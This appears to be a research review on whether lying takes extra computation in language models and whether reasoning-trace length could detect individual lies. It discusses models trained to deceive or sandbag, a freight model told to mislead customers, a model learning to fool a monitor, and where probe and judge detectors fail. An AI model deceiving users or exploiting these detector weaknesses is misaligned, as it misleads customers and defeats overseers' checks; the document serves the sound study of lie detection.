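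Ordinary training also does little to reward speed directly, since a standard network does the same arithmetic for every token. Lying could still be a disadvantage if it took up layers needed for something else, or if it lengthened reasoning traces and training penalized long ones.

### When honesty is the slower computation

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes cases where a false answer takes less work than a true one. In its example, an AI guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. An honest reporter translates those calculations into human terms. A dishonest one works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. The two agree as long as the person can see what is happening, but if a thief tampers with the camera to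 hide the theft, the dishonest reporter still says the diamond is safe.

Penalizing computing time seems to favor honesty, because a dishonest reporter has to simulate a person's reasoning while an honest one can look up information already in the predictor. This may not hold if the predictor represents the world in great detail, perhaps with 10 trillion variables. Translating all of that into "the diamond is gone" could take more computation than simulating the person, whose reasoning doesn't get more complicated as the predictor gets more detailed. For example, a freight model might need thousands of sensor readings to tell whether a cargo is damaged, but only one photo to predict what the customer will believe.

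Another proposal penalizes a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The honest reporter can answer once the predictor has computed that a theft will happen, while the dishonest one has to wait for the predicted video. But this order can reverse when a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute that the viewer will see nothing wrong before it computes whether the theft will happen, so the dishonest reporter can say "the diamond is safe" before the honest one can answer.

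A third proposal, the closest to the problem of keeping up a false story, is to compare the reporter's answers across many situations and penalize suspicious patterns. A dishonest reporter might have to consider a huge number of other situations before answering, which could make honesty the easiest way to stay consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the reporter could still look consistent with little computation, because the checks depend on what people can notice. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive, so consistency remains the most promising of the three reasons to expect lying to take more computation.

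Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* adds that if simulating a person is much faster than honest translation, a disguised version of the simulation would be faster too. All these arguments are about what models could do, not how often real training produces such models.

### What censored models still know

Chinese developers train their models to censor political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used these models to study falsehoods that come from a company's training rather than an experimenter's prompt. They started with 960 questions on 12 topics, selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of those for the main test. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts that an uncensored model had supplied and a different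 model had checked.

Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one fact in 37 percent of its answers, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so in 45 percent. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that tended to produce falsehoods. The models had still learned much of what they left out. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model gave 26 percent of the facts. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, which contained none of the missing facts, it gave 73 percent.

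These falsehoods don't fully fit the working definition of a lie, because an ordinary question is enough to produce them. The model sometimes tells the truth when researchers repeat the question, and it also does so when they change the format. Still, these falsehoods are closer to a stored lie than instructed falsehoods are.

Qwen3-32B gave answers with falsehoods equally often with its reasoning trace on or off, so it didn't need a trace to produce them. The smaller model wrote a trace even when the researchers tried to turn it off, so it can't be tested the same way. The main results don't compare the length of traces before true and false answers, or the model's confidence in those answers. The researchers released their transcripts, which would be a good place to start making these comparisons because the same question sometimes gets both true and false answers.

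Longer contexts also weakened the censorship. Casademunt and colleagues began the conversation with 16 truthfully answered questions on uncensored topics, and DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15 to 77 on a 100-point scale. In the Qwen3 models, even unrelated chat made the answers more honest. A model may find a trained falsehood easy to tell once but become less likely to repeat it as the conversation gets longer. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the earlier answers were truthful. A model keeping up a false story would have its own earlier falsehoods to copy.

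### Censored answers without any reasoning

Some censored answers take fewer tokens than honest ones. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored but three other models didn't flag as harmful. R1 left its reasoning trace empty on these prompts. It then gave a stock positive statement about China 97 percent of the time and refused the rest of the time. However, the researchers counted an answer as censored only if it had no reasoning, so their collection can't show how often censored answers come without reasoning.

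*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) provides the missing comparison. It tested three smaller models that had learned from R1's outputs.

| Model size (parameters) | Skipped reasoning, harmless prompts | Skipped reasoning, harmful prompts | Skipped reasoning, politically sensitive prompts | Skipped reasoning but didn't refuse, sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3% | 2% | 60% | 35% |
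| 7 billion | 2% | 5% | 75% | 44% |
| 32 billion | 2% | 3% | 75% | 33% |

The last column matters most because a short refusal isn't a lie. Many of those answers followed the Chinese government's position, but that doesn't make them all false, since some expressed a political view, for example on Taiwan. The comparison also involves different questions, so it links skipped reasoning to a topic rather than to falsehood. But it shows that training can attach a ready-made answer to a topic and remove the reasoning trace completely. By contrast, the instructed lies that Morales and colleagues measured had longer traces than truthful answers.

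Skipping the reasoning trace doesn't seem to cause R1's censorship. When *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) forced an empty trace on 100 harmless requests, a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 refused only three. R1 also doesn't always skip its reasoning on sensitive topics. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested it on 646 such topics in Chinese and found that its traces included sensitive terms that the final answers left out.

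### Can training shorten the trace of a lie?

A search found no studies that measured reasoning length before and after training a model to deceive. Developers can, however, train a model to write shorter reasoning traces in general. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes efforts to make a reasoning model stop after 20,000 tokens. An early attempt instead raised the share of overlong traces on a set of hard science questions from 18 to 50 percent, because the long examples chosen for training had taught the model to use phrases such as "Alternatively", which lead to more reasoning. The developers also tried training only on the marker that ends a trace. They settled on a limit of 30,000 tokens because the lower limit had hurt test results.

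A limit that high wouldn't affect a lie that takes 800 tokens instead of 400. A penalty on every token might shorten the lie, but it would shorten honest traces too, so the lying traces could still be longer. Training can also change what the model writes in its trace without changing what it does internally. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for using a false fact without naming the prompt as its source, even in the trace. They warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the source.

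Honesty training may also partly explain why lying is harder. *Think Before You Lie* found that deceptive choices were less stable than honest ones, but it studied only models already trained to follow instructions, so its results don't show whether that training caused the instability. If it did, training a model to deceive might make deceptive choices just as stable.

### Which costs would remain?

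For a question that training has covered, a lie may need no more computation than the truth. The model doesn't have to interpret an instruction to lie, choose a false answer or write a reasoning trace. Training it to lie can also weaken any conflict with its earlier honesty training. If the model has stored the false answer well enough, its prediction may settle as early as it would for a true one. Nobody appears to have measured this in a model that still tells the truth elsewhere.

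If the model still uses the truth for other tasks, it has to recognize which answer each situation requires. The freight model must tell customers "two days" but use four days when it plans shifts. Making this distinction takes some capacity in the weights, but a standard network can do it within a forward pass it would run anyway, so it needn't add any arithmetic or reasoning tokens.

New questions are harder to prepare for. A customer might ask why a parcel sent on Monday arrived on Friday if delivery takes two days, and the lying model has to invent an excuse. Training could make it quicker at this, but the model can't store an answer to every possible question. It also can't memorize a false departure date for a particular shipment, because the shipment doesn't exist yet when the company trains the model.

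The remaining difficulty may appear as contradictions rather than extra computation. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. It used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Models were much more consistent about less outrageous falsehoods, probably because these clashed with less of what the models had already learned.

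The company could avoid these contradictions by training the model until it no longer encoded the true delivery time, but then the model would also plan four-day trips as if they took two days.

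## Could a computational signature catch individual lies?

A customer who asks the freight model when the shipment left wants to know whether that one answer is a lie. GPT-OSS-120B typically wrote twice as many reasoning tokens when Morales and colleagues told it to lie, but that ratio comes from comparing about 4,000 lies with about 4,000 truths. Trace lengths vary within each group, so a single trace of 600 tokens could come from either a lie or a true answer.

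### From an average difference to a single answer

The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the chance that it gives a random lie a higher score than a random truth. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1.0. If the score is the length of the trace, the AUC is the chance that the trace for a random lie is longer than the trace for a random truth.

We can estimate this from the ratio of typical lengths, $r$, if we assume that trace lengths vary in a simple way. Suppose their logarithms follow a bell curve for both lies and truths, with the same standard deviation $s$. The difference between the log length of a random lie and that of a random truth then averages $\ln r$. Its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{2}$, because both traces vary. This gives

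$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln r}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

The value of $s$ matters a lot, and the two values used here, 0.5 and 1, are assumptions. At $s = 0.5$, about two thirds of traces are between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical length, which seems plausible for questions of similar difficulty. A mix of easy and hard questions would produce a wider spread. At $s = 1$, about two thirds of traces are between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical length.

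| Model | Lying ÷ truth | AUC, similar questions ($s = 0.5$) | AUC, mixed questions ($s = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.04 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.13 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Gemma's figures slightly understate how well trace length distinguishes its lies from its true answers, because Gemma skipped its trace much more often when telling the truth. If a skipped trace counts as the shortest possible one, Gemma's AUC on similar questions rises from 0.56 to about 0.65.

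To act on an AUC of 0.84, the freight company would have to choose a cutoff length and treat every longer trace as a suspected lie. With GPT-OSS-120B's ratio and similar questions, a cutoff that 10 percent of truths exceed would catch 56 percent of lies, and one that only 1 percent of truths exceed would catch 18 percent.

How much an alarm means also depends on how common lies are. If a share $\pi$ of answers are lies, and the detector catches a share $h$ of lies and falsely flags a share $f$ of truths, the share of alarms that are right is

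$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take 10,000 answers, of which 1 percent, or 100, are lies:

| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of lies, flags 10% of truths | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Trace length, looser cutoff | 56 | 990 | 5% |
| Trace length, stricter cutoff | 18 | 99 | 15% |

The detector in the top row is much better than trace length is likely to be. Under the same assumptions, lying traces would have to be 3.6 times as long as truthful ones to match it on similar questions, and 13 times as long on mixed ones. Even so, 11 of every 12 of its alarms would be for honest answers. In a test where half the answers are lies, 90 percent of its alarms would be correct, so a balanced test can make a detector look far more useful than it would be in ordinary use. *Beyond Liars' Bench* acknowledges that real deployments need strict limits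 on false alarms, which an AUC doesn't set.

### Long traces without any lies

The calculation above leaves out question difficulty, the most common reason for a long trace. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used the length of a model's output to predict whether its answer was correct. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Length is therefore a decent predictor of difficulty and honest mistakes, at least in mathematics, so a company that flagged long traces would mostly flag hard questions.

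The same work calls length "the least portable signal" it measured, because its value changed so much with the task's format. It also found that other signals can reflect length. Counts of words like "maybe" and "wait" predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on a set of mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.81, but adjusting for length lowered the AUC to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Nobody has validated a lie detector based on trace length. Morales and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave detection rates for individual answers to future work. The other candidate signatures haven't been validated either. Nyoma's residual rank separated lies from truths perfectly in the length-matched test, but that test had only 20 facts. A detector with no false alarms in 20 honest answers could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

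Researchers have tested other lie detectors much more thoroughly than length detectors. Most use hidden states or text rather than the amount of computation, so their results don't transfer directly, but they do show which problems a length detector would probably run into.

### Instructed lies and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning trace and answer and rated how likely a lie was. The other three, in the table below, used the model's hidden states or token probabilities.

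On instructed lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This suggests that lying becomes easier to distinguish from honesty as models improve.

The researchers then trained 13 models to lie about themselves. Some held a hidden belief about the user's gender and denied it when asked. Others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. To check that the models held the beliefs they denied, Cooney and colleagues kept only answers whose traces revealed the belief, and tested some of the models on new tasks. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman should use feminine endings when translating her sentences into French. The gender models behaved as intended in 60 to 78 percent of such cases, which is reasonable evidence of a belief, since the tasks didn't strictly require the model to use it.

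The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies it catches and the share of truths it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Hidden states while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Hidden state as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
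| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still scored a lie above a truth three times out of four, but its yes-or-no classifications were barely better than guessing because the cutoff, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. A token cutoff could fail in the same way. If training made a model write at least 900 tokens for every answer, a cutoff of 800 would flag them all, even if its lies were still longer than its truthful answers.

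Training explains only part of these failures. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the same gender-related behavior, the Did-You-Lie probe recovered to 0.85. The other two stayed near 0.5, so they couldn't detect this type of lie even without the training.

The judge did best on the trained liars, scoring 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only answers whose traces revealed the model's belief. The judge also needs access to the trace, which companies often hide.

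Small mistakes in setting a detector's cutoff can change its results a lot. An earlier study reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96 percent of lies with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, and after they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73 percent. If 1 percent of answers were lies, about 43 percent of the corrected detector's alarms would be right.

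More recent work suggests that models trained to lie don't defeat all probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on about 153,000 conversations from what they believe is the largest dataset of its kind. Their most powerful probe combines hidden states from six layers and from all the tokens in the last exchange. They also correct the scores by adding a question after the answer, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", computing the probe's score once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and taking the difference. This cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

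The probe distinguished a lying model's denials of a hidden goal from an honest model's identical denials with an AUC of 0.995. With a cutoff chosen in advance on other data, it caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged 3 percent of the true denials. Cooney and colleagues' probes did much worse in a similar setting. The evidence is therefore stronger against simple probes trained on narrow data than against probes in general.

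Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their training data by length, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting longer conversations. Their result shows that hidden states contain information about lying that doesn't depend on length, but not that lying took extra computation. If 1 percent of answers were lies, even a detector that caught 94 percent of them and wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest answers would make about three false accusations for every correct one.

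### When a detector measures obedience instead

When a model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat, it contradicts what it would normally say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count this as a lie because users get the same false information whatever the reason. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them true answers from the ordinary assistant and half false answers from 15 characters, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*.

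Most earlier probes seemed to handle this well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer came with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one with a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest. The AUC of a probe trained on pairs of true and false replies to the same prompt fell only from 0.91 to 0.90.

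They also investigated what the probes were measuring instead of truth. In one test, the model had to compute 7 + 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All the earlier probes except one scored the wrong answers higher, and the exception gave reversed scores in other tests too. The probes had apparently learned to score obedience as honesty, which makes sense if training rewards a model for both. Some probes also failed when the false answer was the more likely one, or when it matched a belief the prompt gave the character.

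A length detector could confuse honesty and obedience in the opposite direction. Morales and colleagues excluded answers that disobeyed the assigned role, so their data show how long an obedient lie takes but not how long a refusal to lie takes. If the freight model disobeyed its briefing and said "Thursday", it might first write several paragraphs weighing the order against the customer's interests, and the detector would flag the honest answer. This worry is realistic because *Think Before You Lie* found that models generally chose honesty more often after longer reasoning.

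Von Klinski and colleagues got better results by training a new probe partly on cases where the prompt demanded wrong answers. Its AUC stayed above 0.90 for the role-play answers of all three models. Its perfect scores on their other tests are less impressive, because they had designed its training data to deal with those same problems. Other confounders probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but had an AUC of only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

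Prompting a model to play a character might change only what it says, or also what it treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this with truth probes in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, but they put the false statements in the user's messages instead of having the model write them. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from four families to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted between 41 and 89 percent of false beliefs from that time, compared with 3 to 6 percent without the character. The truth probes also shifted toward "true" for the same falsehoods.

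When Ghosh removed from the models' hidden states the direction that the probes used, the effect of the character shrank by only 0 to 13 percent. The probes had found something that changed along with the answers but did little to produce them, so that change may not reflect a sincere change of belief. Ghosh is more confident about the effect than about the mechanism, and tested only simple linear probes.

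Long traces might also accompany lies without helping to produce them. If so, they could disappear in another model or under another prompt even when the model still lies. Signatures in hidden states could disappear too, since *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models represent the same trait differently when they play different characters.

### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

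Almost all the evidence for longer traces comes from instructed lies, so it matters how well detectors built on instructed lies catch spontaneous ones. Luikham's probes transferred less well from instructed lies to spontaneous ones than the other way around. In the spontaneous scenarios, the probes that had to name the type of deception recognized over 99 percent of honest answers, but only 39 percent of omissions and even fewer fabrications. A company using such a detector would see few alarms and might conclude, wrongly, that its model seldom deceived anyone.

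Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler signs, so a probe that learns to find them also finds the more obvious ones. It is also plausible that the labels for spontaneous deception, which a model assigned, contained more errors, and that these errors kept the probe from relying on quirks of the prompts.

Pooling different kinds of lie can hide this problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an overall AUC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama-3.3-70B. But the detector was almost perfect on deceptive answers the prompt had asked for and barely better than guessing on spontaneous ones. Many of the spontaneous answers misled by omission or selective emphasis. In one case about a donation shipment, the supposedly deceptive answer revealed a security breach in nearly the same words as the honest one, and the detector's scores for the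 two differed by less than 0.01. Part of the failure therefore comes from mislabeled answers, since an answer that states the damaging fact is hardly a lie.

One solution would be a separate detector for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested this on ten datasets with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The average AUC was 0.69 with a general probe and 0.80 with the best specialized probe for each dataset. But the researchers chose the specialized probes after seeing the results, so 0.80 is an upper limit. Someone monitoring a real conversation doesn't know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

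Training a model to recognize its own lies had similar limits. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from 12 situations in which models might lie. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but got no higher than 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Transfer depended on surface similarity. For example, training on one false claim of inability helped the models recognize deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

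A length detector might transfer better, because it counts tokens regardless of a lie's subject or wording. But the count would still depend on how the model arrives at the lie. A fabricated excuse may need a long reasoning trace, an omission may need nothing extra, and a lie learned in training may come with no trace.

### Which answers are really lies?

To measure how well any detector works, researchers need answers they can confidently label as lies or truths. Smith and colleagues think the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to progress. They are interested in strategic deception, where a model says something because of what the listener will come to believe. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, so neither is deceiving strategically. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player is thinking about the opponent,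 and would play differently against someone who had seen the cards.

It is often hard to tell which of these a model resembles. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications from biased data, where it was rewarded for favoring certain nationalities. A monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to fool the monitor or may just have picked up a habit. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to see whether the behavior changes. In the freight case, a researcher could tell the model that the customer has already seen the warehouse record. A model that was trying to mislead the customer would then have good reason to stop saying "Tuesday", while one with a trained reflex might keep saying it.

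Planning a lie probably takes more reasoning tokens than lying by reflex, so the mix of lies in a test could affect how useful trace length appears. Trace length could look useless in a test full of reflexive lies even if it worked well for strategic ones, while a test full of elaborate schemes could overstate how well it works on everyday lies.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labeling problem: looking for known falsehoods instead of intent, using reasoning traces as evidence, training models to deceive, collecting cases from real use, and hoping that detectors built on simple lies work on complex ones. They find all five worthwhile but doubt they are enough. One difficulty appears in Cooney and colleagues' study, where the judge used reasoning traces to confirm the lies, which gave an advantage to the detector that read those traces.

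Labels can also be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues labeled their examples automatically, then had GPT-5 review them, which changed about 25 percent of the labels. If random errors affect even 10 percent of the "lie" labels and 10 percent of the "truth" labels, a perfect detector will seem to catch only 90 percent of lies and to flag 10 percent of truths.

Correct labels don't help if lies and truths are worded differently. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examined a dataset in which 125 of one model's 139 lies were false claims not to know an answer. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.92, without any information about the model's computation. A fairer part of the test used only replies that read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

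### Reading the conversation works better

The best results so far come mostly from capable models that read the conversation. Hopkins and colleagues asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether a transcript contained a lie, and got AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99. Asking whether "the AI" had lied worked better than asking "Did you lie?", perhaps because a model playing a role tends to stay in character. Some of these transcripts included an explicit instruction to lie, which makes detection much easier than it would be for a customer.

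In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. The research group EleutherAI led for most of the month with a judge model that had only 9 billion parameters. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the tested model's reply, then broke that reply down into factual claims. It then decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped to cancel out any preference for the first. Its average AUC was 0.926, and adding information from inside the tested model raised this only to 0.945. Another team narrowly beat both scores on the last day.

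Simple probes did worse. EleutherAI later tested five of them on a wide range of datasets, and each gave reversed results on at least one dataset.

But a judge like this mainly checks facts. It can catch a model that calls Panama City a country, though it has no way to check when a particular shipment left a warehouse. EleutherAI tested how much its method depended on knowledge shared by the judge and the model, using 120 trivia questions that all had the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. For half of them, the model could have answered correctly. Three judges got AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76, even though the replies were identical. Whether the judge could answer the question itself predicted the lies even better, with an AUC of about 0.82. The judges seem to have treated questions they could answer as ones the other model could probably answer too.

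EleutherAI also noticed that models often denied true claims immediately but sometimes hedged or built up to a false claim before asserting it. This observation is anecdotal, but if it holds up, a detector based on the length of a lie would work better on invented claims than on flat denials.

### What a token count could add

Trace length might be most useful in the freight case, because outsiders can't check the lie against general knowledge. A token count requires no access to the content of the trace or to hidden states. It takes almost no effort to collect, and a service may report it even when it hides the trace. It would also still be available if future models wrote traces that people couldn't understand.

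A weak signal can help when there is other evidence. With GPT-OSS-120B's ratio and $s = 0.5$, a trace of the typical lying length is 2.8 times as likely to come from a lie as from a truth. If 1 percent of answers are lies, such a trace raises the probability of a lie to less than 3 percent. If the customer already thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a lie, because the tracking page shows nothing before Friday, the same trace would raise that to 54 percent. This assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent. They may not be, because the tracking page makes the question harder to answer, so an honest model would write more too.

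The company could also use trace length to decide which conversations a person should review. In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, a reviewer who checked only answers above the looser cutoff would find a lie in about 1 of every 19, compared with 1 in 100 for answers chosen at random. Most flagged answers would be honest, but flagging them does little harm if the only result is that somebody reads them.

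An auditor who can run the model repeatedly can also average the results to reduce random variation. Even with Gemma's small ratio of 1.11, comparing the average of 100 lying traces with the average of 100 truthful ones on the same question would give an AUC above 0.9. That could show that a certain briefing makes a model write more, but not which of its answers were lies.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they can be one tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. Trace length might fulfill the weak hope, but nothing in the evidence suggests that it could fulfill the strong one on its own.

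### How to test a length detector

Morales and colleagues have released their results, so researchers could start by choosing a cutoff on some of the 210 questions and testing it on the others. This would replace the assumed values of $s$ with measured ones and show how many individual lies the cutoff catches. The findings would still apply only to instructed lies, on short questions, in three models.

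The next test should include honest answers that are likely to have long traces, such as correct answers to hard questions, honest mistakes, and truthful answers given under unusual instructions or pressure to lie. True and false answers should follow the same prompt wherever possible, as in von Klinski and colleagues' role-play test. If the detector flags most of these honest answers, it is measuring difficulty or conflict rather than lying.

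The test should include lies as varied as the truths, with denials, inventions and omissions, as well as spontaneous lies and lies from trained models whose beliefs the researchers have checked independently of the trace. It should also include late turns of long conversations, where a model may be repeating an old lie rather than making up a new one. A model could also come to alter any signal that people measure, so a good result wouldn't stay valid indefinitely.

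Researchers should fix the cutoff before they see the test data and report results at a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on about 300 honest answers, they can be 95 percent confident that it flags fewer than 1 percent of honest answers. They need a separate set of 300 for each type of conversation, because a detector that never flags honest answers to trivia questions may still flag honest replies to difficult customer complaints.

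Finally, researchers could predict lies with simpler methods, using the question's difficulty and the verdict of a judge that reads the conversation, and then test whether adding the token count improves the predictions.
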